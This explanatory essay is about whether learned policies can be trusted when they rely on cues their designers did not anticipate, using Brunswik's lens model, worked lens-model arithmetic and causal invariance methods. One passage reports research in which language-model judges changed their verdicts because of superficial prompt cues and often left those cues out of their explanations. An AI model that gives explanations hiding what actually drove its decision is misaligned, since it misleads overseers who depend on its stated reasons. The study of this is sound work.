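# When to trust a learned policy that relies on cues its designers did not anticipate

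## Cues, their validity and a policy's reliance on them

A learned policy is a rule, acquired by training, that turns what a system observes into a prediction, an answer or an action. The people who train the system usually have some idea of how a good rule would work, but training often produces a rule that works another way. Experimenters once trained rats to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. The rats did well, which was odd because rats have only crude colour vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

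*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) takes this story from a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s. It is an anecdote, with no published counts of rats or trials, but it helps introduce three terms. The criterion is the true state that a policy is meant to get right, in this case which wall had the rewarded colour. A cue is an observable feature that carries some information about a criterion the system cannot observe directly. An unanticipated cue is one the designers did not expect the policy to use, such as the smell of the paint. The label describes only what the experimenters knew, and the smell was still a very good guide to the criterion inside that maze.

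Training adjusts a policy to make fewer errors on a set of examples, and the policy can come to rely on any feature that lowers the error, whether or not its designers had that feature in mind. In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures give no basis for choosing among these rules, so a designer's reasons for wanting the shape rule must come from outside the data.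 Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, make the general point that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which of them they get.

An unplanned cue is therefore an ordinary product of training. What matters is how good the cue is, and where.

### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a framework for this question while studying perception. He pictured judgment as a lens, an image that Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace in *Brunswik's Lens Model* to his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik himself focused on experiments and measurement.

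*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of guessing a stranger's age. In a diagram of the task, the stranger's actual age (the criterion) is on the left, the observer's judgment is on the right, and the cues (hair colour, skin, posture and clothing) are between them. Lines spread from the age to the cues, because age affects each of them to some degree, and then converge on the judgment, much as a convex lens gathers light that has spread from a point.

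The left half of the picture shows cue validity, which is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion in a given environment. An environment is a setting with its own statistical relations between cues and criterion, such as one hospital, one year or one group of users. The right half shows cue utilization, which is how strongly a cue influences the judge's output. Researchers commonly express both as correlations. Another correlation, called achievement, spans the whole lens and relates the judgments to the criterion. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 1955 study in which Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median achievement, measured against the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, was 0.47.

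Validities vary a good deal even among cues that everybody uses. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports figures for cues to distance in magazine photographs. Height in the picture correlated at about 0.6 with real distance, the number of things between two objects at about 0.4, and brightness at about 0.2. Each figure rests on 75 instances from 12 pictures. The real distances were estimated from the photographs themselves, and Brunswik expected to revise the figures.

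Utilization need not follow validity. A judge can ignore a good cue or rely heavily on a poor one, which Brunswik thought probably happens in many social stereotypes. He argued that a well-adjusted organism should give the most weight to the cues with the highest validity. Matching measures how closely a policy's weighting of the listed cues agrees with the best weighting in that environment. It is one term of the lens model equation, which splits achievement into components.

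Cues can also be redundant. Grey hair and lined skin tend to occur together, so an observer who cannot see the hair can still get some of the same information from the skin. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, collects passages in which Brunswik treats such substitution as the organism's main remedy for the low validity of single cues. Redundancy also makes a policy harder to study, because when two cues nearly always agree, a correlation between one of them and the policy's output does not show which one the policy uses.

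Brunswik's own term for cue validity was "ecological validity", which psychologists now mostly use to mean how closely an experiment resembles ordinary life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, attribute the change partly to confusion with another of Brunswik's ideas, that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In his sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue in a particular environment, which may be artificial, and not a property of a study. Brunswik complained about experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one. The colour of the door then has a validity of 1, and Holleman and colleagues explain that this made him doubt the results would carry over to natural surroundings. A training set can likewise contain a cue that is perfectly valid there but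 may not be elsewhere.

"Cue validity" also has another technical meaning. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes its use in research on quick rules of thumb, where it is the proportion of correct choices a cue yields when it distinguishes between two options. If we simply count correct choices, a cue that was right on its only trial scores 1, as does one that was right on all 150 of its trials. A Bayesian estimate that allows for the number of trials gives them about 0.67 and 0.99 respectively. Correlations from small samples call for the same caution.

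Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six families of open-weight language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. After post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, most of the models treated long words, many nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI. This was backwards for the chat messages in the study. Current models had written the AI messages to sound like a private group chat, and those messages were less noun-heavy than the students' own. Laubrock suspects that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing but could not test this directly.

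A training experiment in the same paper shows more plainly that a cue's validity depends on the environment. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were inverted on the chats. It now judged human messages more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages. The cues were valid for news but had a different validity in the chats.

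Policies with similar accuracy can use cues differently. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model to an organization's past decisions and to language models' decisions on the same cases, then compared the weights. On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, models whose weights resembled the court's also tended to reach its verdicts (the correlation was 0.85 across ten models and three kinds of prompt). On consumer credit cases, accuracy was much less informative about a model's policy. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar accuracies, 52.5% and 48.3%, on a set where guessing gives 50%, but DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% good. The weights are only a summary of a policy, since a linear model captured just part of how the court decided.

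Asking the model what it relied on is a poor substitute for this sort of estimate. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes experiments that added superficial information, such as a note about where an answer came from, to the prompts of language models grading pairs of answers. The models often changed their verdicts and often did not mention the information in their explanations. However, cues about ethnicity barely affected any model's verdicts. Some of the models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, are now old.

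### Foreseen, causal, lasting

People arguing about unexpected cues tend to conflate whether the designers foresaw the cue, whether it causes the criterion, and whether its validity will last. Any of these can be true without the others.

Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night is related to the range of the tide, because the phase of the moon drives both. (The relation is not a straight line, since tides are large at both new moon and full moon, but a model can learn a curve.) On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second, so the brightness does not cause the tide, because dimming the night would not change it. Suppose engineers give a tide-predicting model the readings of every sensor on a harbour wall and later discover that it relies on a light meter, which they had not planned. The cue will keep working for as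 long as the moon goes round, unless something else changes the light at the meter, such as a new street lamp. A claim that a cue will stay valid is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions under which the cue works.

The light meter is also an incidental cue, meaning that it predicts the criterion but is not part of what the designers thought the task was about. Causal knowledge would help the engineers guess when the meter might be misleading, and some formal definitions of stability start from causes, but a cue can keep predicting the criterion without being a cause of it.

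Brunswik gives an example of the opposite case, a foreseen cue that fails. During the Second World War, examiners had American inductees set two or three rods at equal depth, in a display with almost no depth cues except those that come from having two eyes. The examiners chose this test on the reasonable assumption that a pilot who cannot judge depth would have trouble landing. According to Brunswik, people came to agree that the scores had no appreciable correlation with how flyers performed in such situations, though he gives no figures. He thought this was because the test and the cockpit had almost no cues in common. He added that a "seemingly unrelated test" may turn out to have better statistical validity.

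Designers therefore have reason to measure a cue's validity when it surprises them and, based on the evidence from the rods, also when it does not.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

The usual word for a bad cue is "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable affects both. By that standard the light meter is spurious, however well it predicts the tide. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. To find out what they do mean, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and retrieved 713. They screened a random 200, kept 49 and added 16 that those papers cited. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a set of categories and applied it to the rest of the retrieved papers. The final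 sample in their study, published in *Big Data & Society*, has 287 papers.

Only 12 of the 287 papers based their objection to a correlation on causation. The most common objection, made in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize beyond the training data. In 104 papers, the objection was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, as when an image classifier uses the background behind a bird to identify the kind of bird. Harm, often to a social group, was cited in 80 papers, and 53 objected that the model reasons differently from people, for instance by relying on the texture of an animal's coat where people use its shape. Many papers gave more than one reason, so the counts overlap.

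The counts show how researchers justify a label but do not measure how often the cues fail. The search was also likely to miss papers about odd cues that proved reliable, because those papers would have had little reason to use the search terms.

Some well-known cues, such as the metal marker in the corner of chest X-rays that a pneumonia detector relied on, fail on all four grounds and so don't show how the grounds differ. Other cues fail on some grounds but not others. Online abuse is aimed disproportionately at certain minorities, so the mention of such a group is a stable cue to toxic language, and Bell and Wang accept that it generalizes. But it fails on harm, because a filter that uses it will also remove harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Flowers often appear in photographs of insects, and one of the surveyed papers calls them spurious because a flower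 is not part of an insect. That judgment depends on the task being to label a single object, since a flower is relevant to a description of the whole scene.

Human-likeness is perhaps the weakest of the four as a general test. People differ in how they see, with measurable variation between cultures. In medicine, the aim is often to do better than a human judge, which may require cues that no human uses. Matching past human decisions can also be the wrong goal. In the credit data that Weller and Barkett used, an applicant's sex and marital status had about as much weight in the bank's past decisions as length of employment. A model that copied those weights would reproduce any discrimination in them.

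From here on, a spurious cue is one that is valid in training but fails in an environment where people will use the policy. A robust cue is one whose relation to the criterion holds well enough across those environments. A distribution shift is any difference between the training environment and the environment of use. These definitions are based on generalization, so applying them requires stating which environments count, which Bell and Wang found researchers seldom do. The smell of paint was spurious for an experimenter who wanted rats that could sort colours anywhere, but robust for one who only needed them to run that maze with that paint. A cue that is stable and harmful, like the mention of a minority in a toxicity filter, is not spurious in this sense. There may still be a decisive objection to using it, but the objection must be based on the harm.

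## How a change of environment alters a policy's accuracy

When a cue fails, a policy may lose almost no accuracy or may end up doing worse than guessing. Classifying the cue as robust or spurious is not enough to determine the size of the loss. The lens model equation can be used to calculate the loss because it separates the environment's contribution to achievement from the policy's.

### The equation and its terms

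Suppose an analyst has a record of past cases, with the criterion, the policy's output and the values of some cues for each. These are the listed cues, and the policy may also be using others. The analyst fits two linear regressions to the same list. One predicts the criterion, and its weights are the best linear weights for that environment. The other predicts the policy's output, and its weights summarize how the policy uses the cues. Each regression splits its target into a prediction and a residual, which is whatever the listed cues leave unexplained:

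criterion = prediction_e + residual_e

output = prediction_s + residual_s

Here e marks the environment and s the judge or policy. If the analyst first rescales the criterion and the output to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is simply the average of their product. Multiplying out the two lines gives four products. The two that pair a prediction with a residual average to zero, because least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every listed cue and so with any weighted sum of them. That leaves prediction times prediction and residual times residual. The average of each product is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which gives

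r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1−R_e²)(1−R_s²))

The left side of the equation, r_a, is achievement. R_e is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction from the listed cues, so it measures how well the best weighting of those cues predicts the criterion. R_s is the same correlation for the policy's output. G, called matching, is the correlation between the two predictions, and C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of five decades of lens model studies, takes this form of the equation from a 1964 paper by Tucker.

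Psychologists usually interpret R_s as a measure of consistency, because a person who sees the same case twice may answer differently. Many trained models always give the same output for the same input, so a low R_s for them means that the policy is using unlisted cues or using the listed ones nonlinearly.

A policy can apply the wrong weights very consistently. In the credit decisions that Weller and Barkett studied, a regression on the listed cues predicted each language model's choices well. Given one applicant the model had accepted and one it had rejected, the regression ranked them correctly 91% to 94% of the time. Yet the similarity between the models' weights and the bank's ranged only from −0.25 to 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. These two measures are counterparts of R_s and G, respectively, but not the same statistics.

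### What happens when one cue weakens

Take a policy with two uncorrelated cues, both standardized. The designers expected it to use the first, which has a validity of 0.5 in training. They did not expect the second, which has a validity of 0.6. The policy weights the cues by those validities:

output = 0.5 × expected cue + 0.6 × unexpected cue

The variance of the output is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, so its standard deviation is 0.78. Its covariance with the criterion is also 0.61, and dividing this covariance by the standard deviation gives an achievement of 0.78. Since the policy uses the best weights and has no noise, G and R_s are both 1 and R_e is 0.78.

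If the policy moves to an environment where the unexpected cue has a different validity, v, and everything else stays the same, its achievement becomes (0.25 + 0.6v) / 0.78.

| Validity of the unexpected cue | R_e | G | Achievement using both cues | Achievement using the expected cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (training) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
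| −0.6 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

In the row for zero, accuracy falls for two reasons. The environment now offers less information, so no policy limited to these cues could do better than 0.50. Accuracy falls further, to 0.32, because the policy still gives weight to a cue that now only adds noise.

In the last row, the environment is as predictable as it was in training. A policy that reversed the sign of one weight would score 0.78 again, so the whole loss comes from matching. Such reversals do occur, as in Laubrock's pilot work with the German chat messages described earlier, which asked GPT-5.4-mini how confident it was in its judgments of authorship. Its ratings ranked a human and an AI message in the right order only 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the prompt, while guessing would give 50%. Laubrock points out that a general bias towards answering "human" cannot produce this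 result, since it would shift all the ratings together without changing their order.

A policy that had never learned the unexpected cue would have an accuracy of 0.50 throughout. The two policies are equally accurate when v is about 0.23, so in this example the unexpected cue can lose about 60% of its validity before the policy would be more accurate without it.

### When the important cue is not on the list

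The table assumes that the analyst knows about both cues, but analysts often don't know about an unanticipated one. Suppose the analyst lists only the expected cue. In the training environment, R_e is now 0.50, because the expected cue alone predicts the outcome no better than that. R_s is 0.64, because the expected cue accounts for only part of the policy's output. G is 1, because both regressions give the single listed cue a positive weight. The first term of the equation is 1 × 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32.

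Achievement is still 0.78, so the other 0.46 must come from the second term. The policy's residuals contain only the unexpected cue, and the criterion's residuals contain that cue plus noise. The correlation between the two sets, C, is about 0.69. Multiplying C by √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.41)), or about 0.67, gives 0.46.

The policy loses exactly that 0.46 if the unexpected cue is no longer valid, as the 0.32 in the table shows. An analyst who did not know about that cue could therefore calculate how much of the policy's success the listed cue does not explain.

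The split is this clean only because, in this example, the two cues are uncorrelated in both environments, the policy is linear and has no noise, and the listed cue's validity and both cues' spreads stay the same. If the cues were correlated, the regressions would attribute some of the unlisted cue's effect to the listed cue, and part of the 0.46 would move into the first term. If the effect of one cue on the policy's output depends on another cue, Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to assess.

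Nonlinear use of a listed cue also contributes to C. For example, a straight line fitted to the brightness of the night and tidal range would be nearly flat. If the tide-predicting model that relied on brightness had learned the true curve, almost all its success would therefore appear in the second term, even with brightness on the list. An analyst who finds a large C can add squares and products of the listed cues to both regressions and check whether C shrinks. Any C that remains is better evidence of a missing cue than the original value was.

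Researchers have disagreed about how much this term, C, matters. A diagram in *Error parsing* (2015) labels it "Unmodeled Knowledge". Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, call it "Model Error" and leave it out of their extended equation because it is typically negligible in human judgment. It may be small partly because experimenters usually give people the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 in such tasks but 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to work out the cue values, and often the cues themselves. They infer that these judges relied on information the investigators had left out. The comparison is imperfect because many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those. But a policy trained on raw images or text is much more like a judge who has to find the cues, so there is little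 reason to expect C to be negligible for it.

A C of zero is only weak evidence that the policy uses no unlisted cues. If the policy uses an unlisted cue that has no validity in the environment where the analyst tests it, the two sets of residuals are uncorrelated and the only sign of the cue is a low R_s. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to judges who have different sets of cues, but an analyst still has to know what the other cues are.

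### Deciding whether to keep the cue

Suppose the designers now know about the unexpected cue and must decide whether to remove it. They think it will either stay at 0.6 or fall to zero. Keeping the cue raises achievement by 0.28 if it stays at 0.6 (0.78 against 0.50) and lowers achievement by 0.18 if it falls to zero (0.32 against 0.50). Expected achievement is higher with the cue as long as the chance of a fall to zero is below about 61%. If the cue might instead reverse to −0.6, keeping it could lower achievement by 0.64, so the chance of a reversal would have to be below about 30%.

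These limits are surprisingly generous, and they depend on measuring accuracy by correlation. Kirlik and Strauss show that correlation does not depend on the level or scale of the judgments. Estimates of an aircraft's distance can average 11 miles or 80 miles and correlate perfectly with the true distances either way. They recommend adding a skill score from weather forecasting, which compares the judge's mean squared error with that of someone who always guesses the average true value. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the constant guess.

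In the worked example, the two-cue policy has a skill score of 0.61 in training, and the policy with only the expected cue has 0.25. If the unexpected cue collapses, the two-cue policy drops to −0.11. Its outputs still correlate positively with the criterion, but they vary far too much given how little information they now carry about it, so a constant guess would have smaller errors. Keeping the unexpected cue gives a higher expected skill score only if the chance of collapse is below 50%, or, where the risk is a reversal, if the chance of reversal is below 25%.

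Whether to keep the cue also depends on how much worse some errors are than others. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, multiplied every loss by a constant to represent a more or less "exacting" environment. This changed the size of the differences between decision rules but not their ranking. A loss that falls mainly on the bad outcome does change the decision. If a drop in achievement below 0.50 matters ten times as much as an equal gain above it, the designers should keep the cue only while the chance of collapse is below about 14%, or the chance of a reversal is below about 4%. If they care only about the worst case, they should drop the cue whenever collapse is possible, which is the attitude behind methods that restrict a policy to causal features.

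Designers who can retrain the policy can do better by reducing the cue's weight than by keeping it in full or dropping the cue. Suppose the chance of collapse is 50%. Keeping the full weight of 0.6 gives an expected achievement of 0.55, and dropping the cue gives 0.50. Halving the weight to 0.3 gives 0.74 if the cue holds and 0.43 if it collapses, for an average of 0.58. The best weight for expected achievement in this example is the cue's expected validity, so removing the cue is right only when that expectation is zero or negative. The worst-case rule still rules out any positive weight, because even a small one lowers achievement if the cue turns to noise.

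All of this requires a probability that the cue will fail. The equation does not provide one, and the training data alone cannot, because the cue never failed there.

### Redundancy and substitution

The cues so far have been uncorrelated, but real cues usually overlap, so one can substitute for another. Brunswik called this substitution vicarious functioning. *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning* (Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann, 2025) distinguishes it from vicarious mediation, which is the availability of substitute cues in the task itself. In an example borrowed from Kenneth Hammond, pigeons that navigate by the sun can use the earth's magnetic field when clouds hide the sun. The environment has to provide the magnetic field (vicarious mediation), and the pigeon has to be able to use it (vicarious functioning).

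A learned policy may never acquire the second route. Adelman and colleagues note that when two cues are perfectly correlated, a judge needs only one of them, and different judges can do equally well with different ones. Suppose that the unexpected cue in the worked example has an exact copy in training. One policy puts the weight of 0.6 on the original, another puts it on the copy, and a third gives each 0.3. All three have an achievement of 0.78, so no test of accuracy in the training environment can tell them apart.

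Suppose the copy then becomes pure noise. The policy that used the original stays at 0.78, the policy that used the copy falls to 0.32, and the one that split its weight falls only to 0.66. If instead the copy stays perfect but the thing both cues measure stops being related to the criterion, all three policies fall to 0.32. Spreading weight over several cues helps when one of them fails on its own, but not when their shared source fails. An inspector who finds that a policy relies on ten cues should therefore not be reassured if all ten are versions of the same measurement.

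How well a policy copes with a new environment depends partly on why its cues agree. Grey hair and lined skin go together largely because age affects both, and dyeing the hair does not smooth the skin. An analyst can check for this by comparing cases with the same value of the criterion, in this example people of the same age. If the two cues are still strongly correlated, they share some influence besides age, and a change in that influence could make both unreliable at once. The check can miss a common cause of failure that arises only in the new environment.

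Unlike the pigeon, even the policy that split its weight could not switch cues, because its weights were fixed. If it could detect that the copy had broken, it could shift its weight to the original and recover the full 0.78. A hidden sun is easy to notice, but a cue that is no longer valid usually looks the same as before. Without feedback on the true outcomes, a policy may have no sign that it should switch.

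Karelaia and Hogarth found that cue redundancy had no significant effect on human achievement once they controlled for the number of cues and for predictability, although Brunswik's theory would suggest a benefit. Without those controls, achievement averaged 0.61 in tasks with no redundancy and 0.54 in tasks with a lot of it, but much of that gap may reflect the larger number of cues in redundant tasks. They also admit that the method is poorly suited to the question, because it estimates one fixed set of weights for each judge and so cannot represent someone who relies on different cues in different cases.

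The use of C described above can also fail when cues are redundant. If the policy relies on the original cue but only the copy is on the analyst's list, the regression on the listed cues reproduces the output perfectly, so R_s is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. The analyst would have no sign that the policy uses an unlisted cue until the copy stopped matching the original.

### Equal weights and simpler rules

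Fitting weights precisely to the cues' validities may have little benefit if those validities are likely to change. In the worked example, a policy that weights the two cues equally has an achievement of 0.778 in training, compared with 0.781 for the fitted weights. When the unexpected cue's validity falls to 0.3, equal weights achieve 0.57 and the fitted weights 0.55. When it falls to zero, equal weights achieve 0.35 and the fitted weights 0.32.

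The best-known case for equal weights is Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which compared several ways of weighting cues, using data from earlier studies. In one study the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology students in Illinois from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Other students' judgments had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Regression weights gave a correlation of 0.57 when applied to students outside the sample used to fit them, and equal weights gave 0.60. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights, fixing only their signs, and these predicted about as well as regression models of the human judges' decisions.

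The reason is what Dawes calls a "flat maximum": weights near the best ones produce nearly the same output. If two cues are uncorrelated, a rule that gives the second twice the weight of the first has a correlation of 0.80 with a rule that does the reverse. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.93. A high value of G therefore does not prove that a policy's weights are close to the best ones. Regression weights also fit chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes thought they needed at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights.

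With plenty of data, regression can do better than equal weights. In telling psychosis from neurosis using 11 personality-test scores from 861 patients, regression reached 0.46 on fresh cases and equal weights reached 0.34. Equal weights also require cues on a common scale, and the cues should not be negatively correlated. If the two cues in the last paragraph had a correlation of −0.5, the agreement between the opposite rules would fall to 0.50.

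Applying this argument to unexpected cues raises a more serious difficulty. Dawes's comparisons tested weights on new people from much the same population, so they show that equal weights resist sampling error, but not what happens when an environment changes. The argument can reasonably be extended to validities that drift up and down without changing sign, as the arithmetic above does. But for every one of his models, people already knew whether each cue should have a positive or negative weight. They knew without looking at the data, for example, that better test scores go with better grades. With an unanticipated cue, the training data may be the only evidence for its sign, and if the sign reverses, equal weights are little help. In the worked example they give −0.07 where the fitted weights give −0.14.

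Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how well several simple rules would choose the better of two options from three cues. One rule, take-the-best, checks the cues in order of validity and follows the first that clearly favours an option. Another uses only the most valid cue, and a third stops as soon as two cues agree. No rule was best in every environment. Weighting the cues equally worked best when they were equally valid, and relying on one cue worked well when validities were very unequal and the cues overlapped a good deal. A person weighing all three cues had to weight them almost ideally, and with almost perfect consistency, to beat the better of the simple rules.

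Take-the-best and the single-cue rule need the cues in the right order, and Hogarth and Karelaia found that they could lose much of their accuracy when the order was wrong. An order learned in one environment may be wrong in the next. In the worked example, the unexpected cue is the most valid one in training. A policy that used only that cue would be simpler than any of the others, but its achievement would fall from 0.60 in training to zero after a collapse.

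## Conditions under which a cue's validity carries over

Since training data from one environment cannot show how likely an unexpected cue is to fail, many researchers use causal reasoning instead. Grey hair is an effect of age, so a fashion for hair dye changes how well hair colour predicts age without changing anyone's age. Changing a cause of the criterion, however, changes the criterion too. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) expect a causal mechanism to be a property of the physical world that does not depend on what we feed into it. On this view, a policy that uses only the causes of the criterion will keep working when other things change. A weaker view, which does not require causation, is that any cue can be trusted if it has the same relation to the criterion in every environment.

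### Stable features

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, call a feature stable if, once we know its value, knowing the environment tells us nothing more about the criterion:

P(criterion | feature, environment) = P(criterion | feature)

A feature can be stable across environments even if its validity changes. Suppose the criterion equals a feature plus noise, and both the feature and the noise have a variance of 1. The feature's validity is then 0.71. In an environment where the feature's variance is only 0.25, its validity is 0.45. The feature is still stable, because a given value of it leads to the same prediction as before. It provides less information in the second environment, but the policy's weight on it is still right.

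Stability is also no guide to accuracy. A policy that ignores its input and always gives the same answer passes many tests of stability. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a more interesting example, with one cause and one effect of the criterion:

cause = noise with variance σ²

criterion = cause + noise with variance σ²

effect = criterion + noise with variance 1

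The two training environments have σ² equal to 10 and 20. The best weight for a policy that uses only the cause is 1 in both. For a policy that uses only the effect, it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so the effect is unstable, but it still gives much lower error than the cause. Where σ² is 10, the mean squared error is 0.95 using the effect and 10 using the cause. If designers used the weight of 0.952 where σ² is 20, the error would be about 1.0, compared with 20 for the cause.

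The effect predicts worse than the cause only if something interferes with it. When σ² is 10, a fault that added a constant to every reading of the effect would make the cause the better predictor only if the constant exceeded about 3.2, or 70% of the effect's standard deviation. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow for environments where the effect is stuck at a million, which would make a policy that relied on it useless. The argument for using only the cause therefore depends on treating such environments as a real possibility.

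### Searching for stable cues

Designers often do not know which cues are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, search for them by comparing environments. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

1. Choose a set of candidate cues and fit one regression of the criterion on them, using the data from all environments.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and the same variance in every environment, and reject the set if they do not.
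3. Do this for every possible set of cues, including the empty set.
4. Keep only the cues that appear in every set that survived.

If the tests have a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every cue kept is a cause of the criterion, because the full set of causes passes its test 95% of the time, and when it does, step 4 keeps only cues from that set. The analyst does not need to know what differed between the environments, but the differences must not directly affect the criterion. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences the criterion.

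One illustration of the test uses experiments in which researchers knocked out genes. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. With a second gene's activity as a predictor, the difference was no longer significant. This makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity, although a test with too little data can also miss a real difference.

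The method protects against false causes by often returning nothing. With a single environment, every set that fits passes, including the empty set, so no cue appears in all of them and the method keeps none. Redundant cues can have the same effect. Suppose the engineers in the earlier tide example had recorded both the phase of the moon and the brightness of the night, and every night was clear. Each cue would pass on its own, so neither would appear in every passing set. The search also becomes very long, since 20 candidate cues make more than a million sets.

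The environments must also differ in useful ways. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show whether a relation is stable. Splitting the data by something that the criterion affects, such as sorting patients by a later complication of their disease, can make even true causes look unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources, which destroys the record of how relations varied between sources.

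Invariant risk minimization is meant for inputs such as images, where no one can list the candidate causes. It divides a policy into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. Training aims to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

Enforcing this exactly is difficult, so the practical version uses a penalty. It treats the final classifier as a multiplier fixed at 1. For each environment, the training program calculates how quickly the error would change if the multiplier moved slightly from 1. If this slope is zero, rescaling the features would not reduce the error in that environment. The program squares the slopes, multiplies them by a chosen constant and adds them to the ordinary training error.

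Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every shape would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green, so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

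Ordinary training on the pooled pictures gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey pictures scored about 73% in both, so the method removed most of the reliance on colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the cue to ignore. This worked because a red picture had an 80% chance of being a high digit in one training environment and a 90% chance in the other, while shape predicted the digit equally well in both.

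### The worst-case guarantee

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a result that shows why stable cues are appealing. If the criterion has the same relation to some set of cues in every environment, including unseen ones, and the other cues can change in any way, then no policy has a smaller maximum error than the one that best predicts the criterion from the stable set.

For any environment that meets the condition, we can construct a second environment in which the stable cues and the criterion behave identically but all other cues are pure noise. No policy can beat the stable one in the second environment, because the other cues carry no information there. The stable policy ignores those cues, so it has the same error in both environments. So for every environment where the stable policy does badly, there is one where any rival does at least as badly.

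This theorem is not stated in terms of causes, so applying it to them requires further assumptions. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) gives these assumptions. The policy must observe all the direct causes of the criterion, and the way they produce it must not change. The paper's version also requires that every kind of input in the new environment occur in training.

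Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors, because a worst-case guarantee can be a poor guide to the typical case. In their model, the criterion affects a cue with a different strength in each environment. If the strengths vary around zero, a policy that ignores the cue does better on average than one fitted to the pooled data. If they vary around some other value, it does better only when they vary enough. This agrees with the earlier worked example, where a cue deserved no weight if its expected validity was zero but some weight if it was positive.

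### Causal cues that fail and other cues that last

In Bell and Wang's tide example, the brightness of the night does not cause the tide, but it is a stable feature as long as nothing else alters the light. The phase of the moon drives both, so it is the safer cue if clouds may arrive. A model that relies on either cue needs adjustment before it is used at another harbour. Although the moon's phase is a true cause of the tide, the model omits another cause, the shape of the coast, which affects how far the same moon moves the water.

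Symptoms are useful cues to a disease, although they are its effects. Tople and colleagues accept that a policy may need them, but note that this assumes that nobody will intervene on the symptoms and that the policy observes all their causes. Cough medicine would violate the first assumption by suppressing a symptom, and a week of smoky air would violate the second if the policy had no data on air quality.

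A symptom's predictive value can change even without any interference. Suppose 90% of people with a disease have a cough, and so do 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has a 90% chance of having it. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, the chance is 50%. The disease causes coughs at the same rate in both clinics, but the cough is not a stable feature because the base rate differs. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) makes the general point that there may be no fixed predictor that is stable across environments, even after removing the influence of spurious factors. If base rates shift only a little, the predictor from training is still close to the best, and the paper suggests that such small shifts are common.

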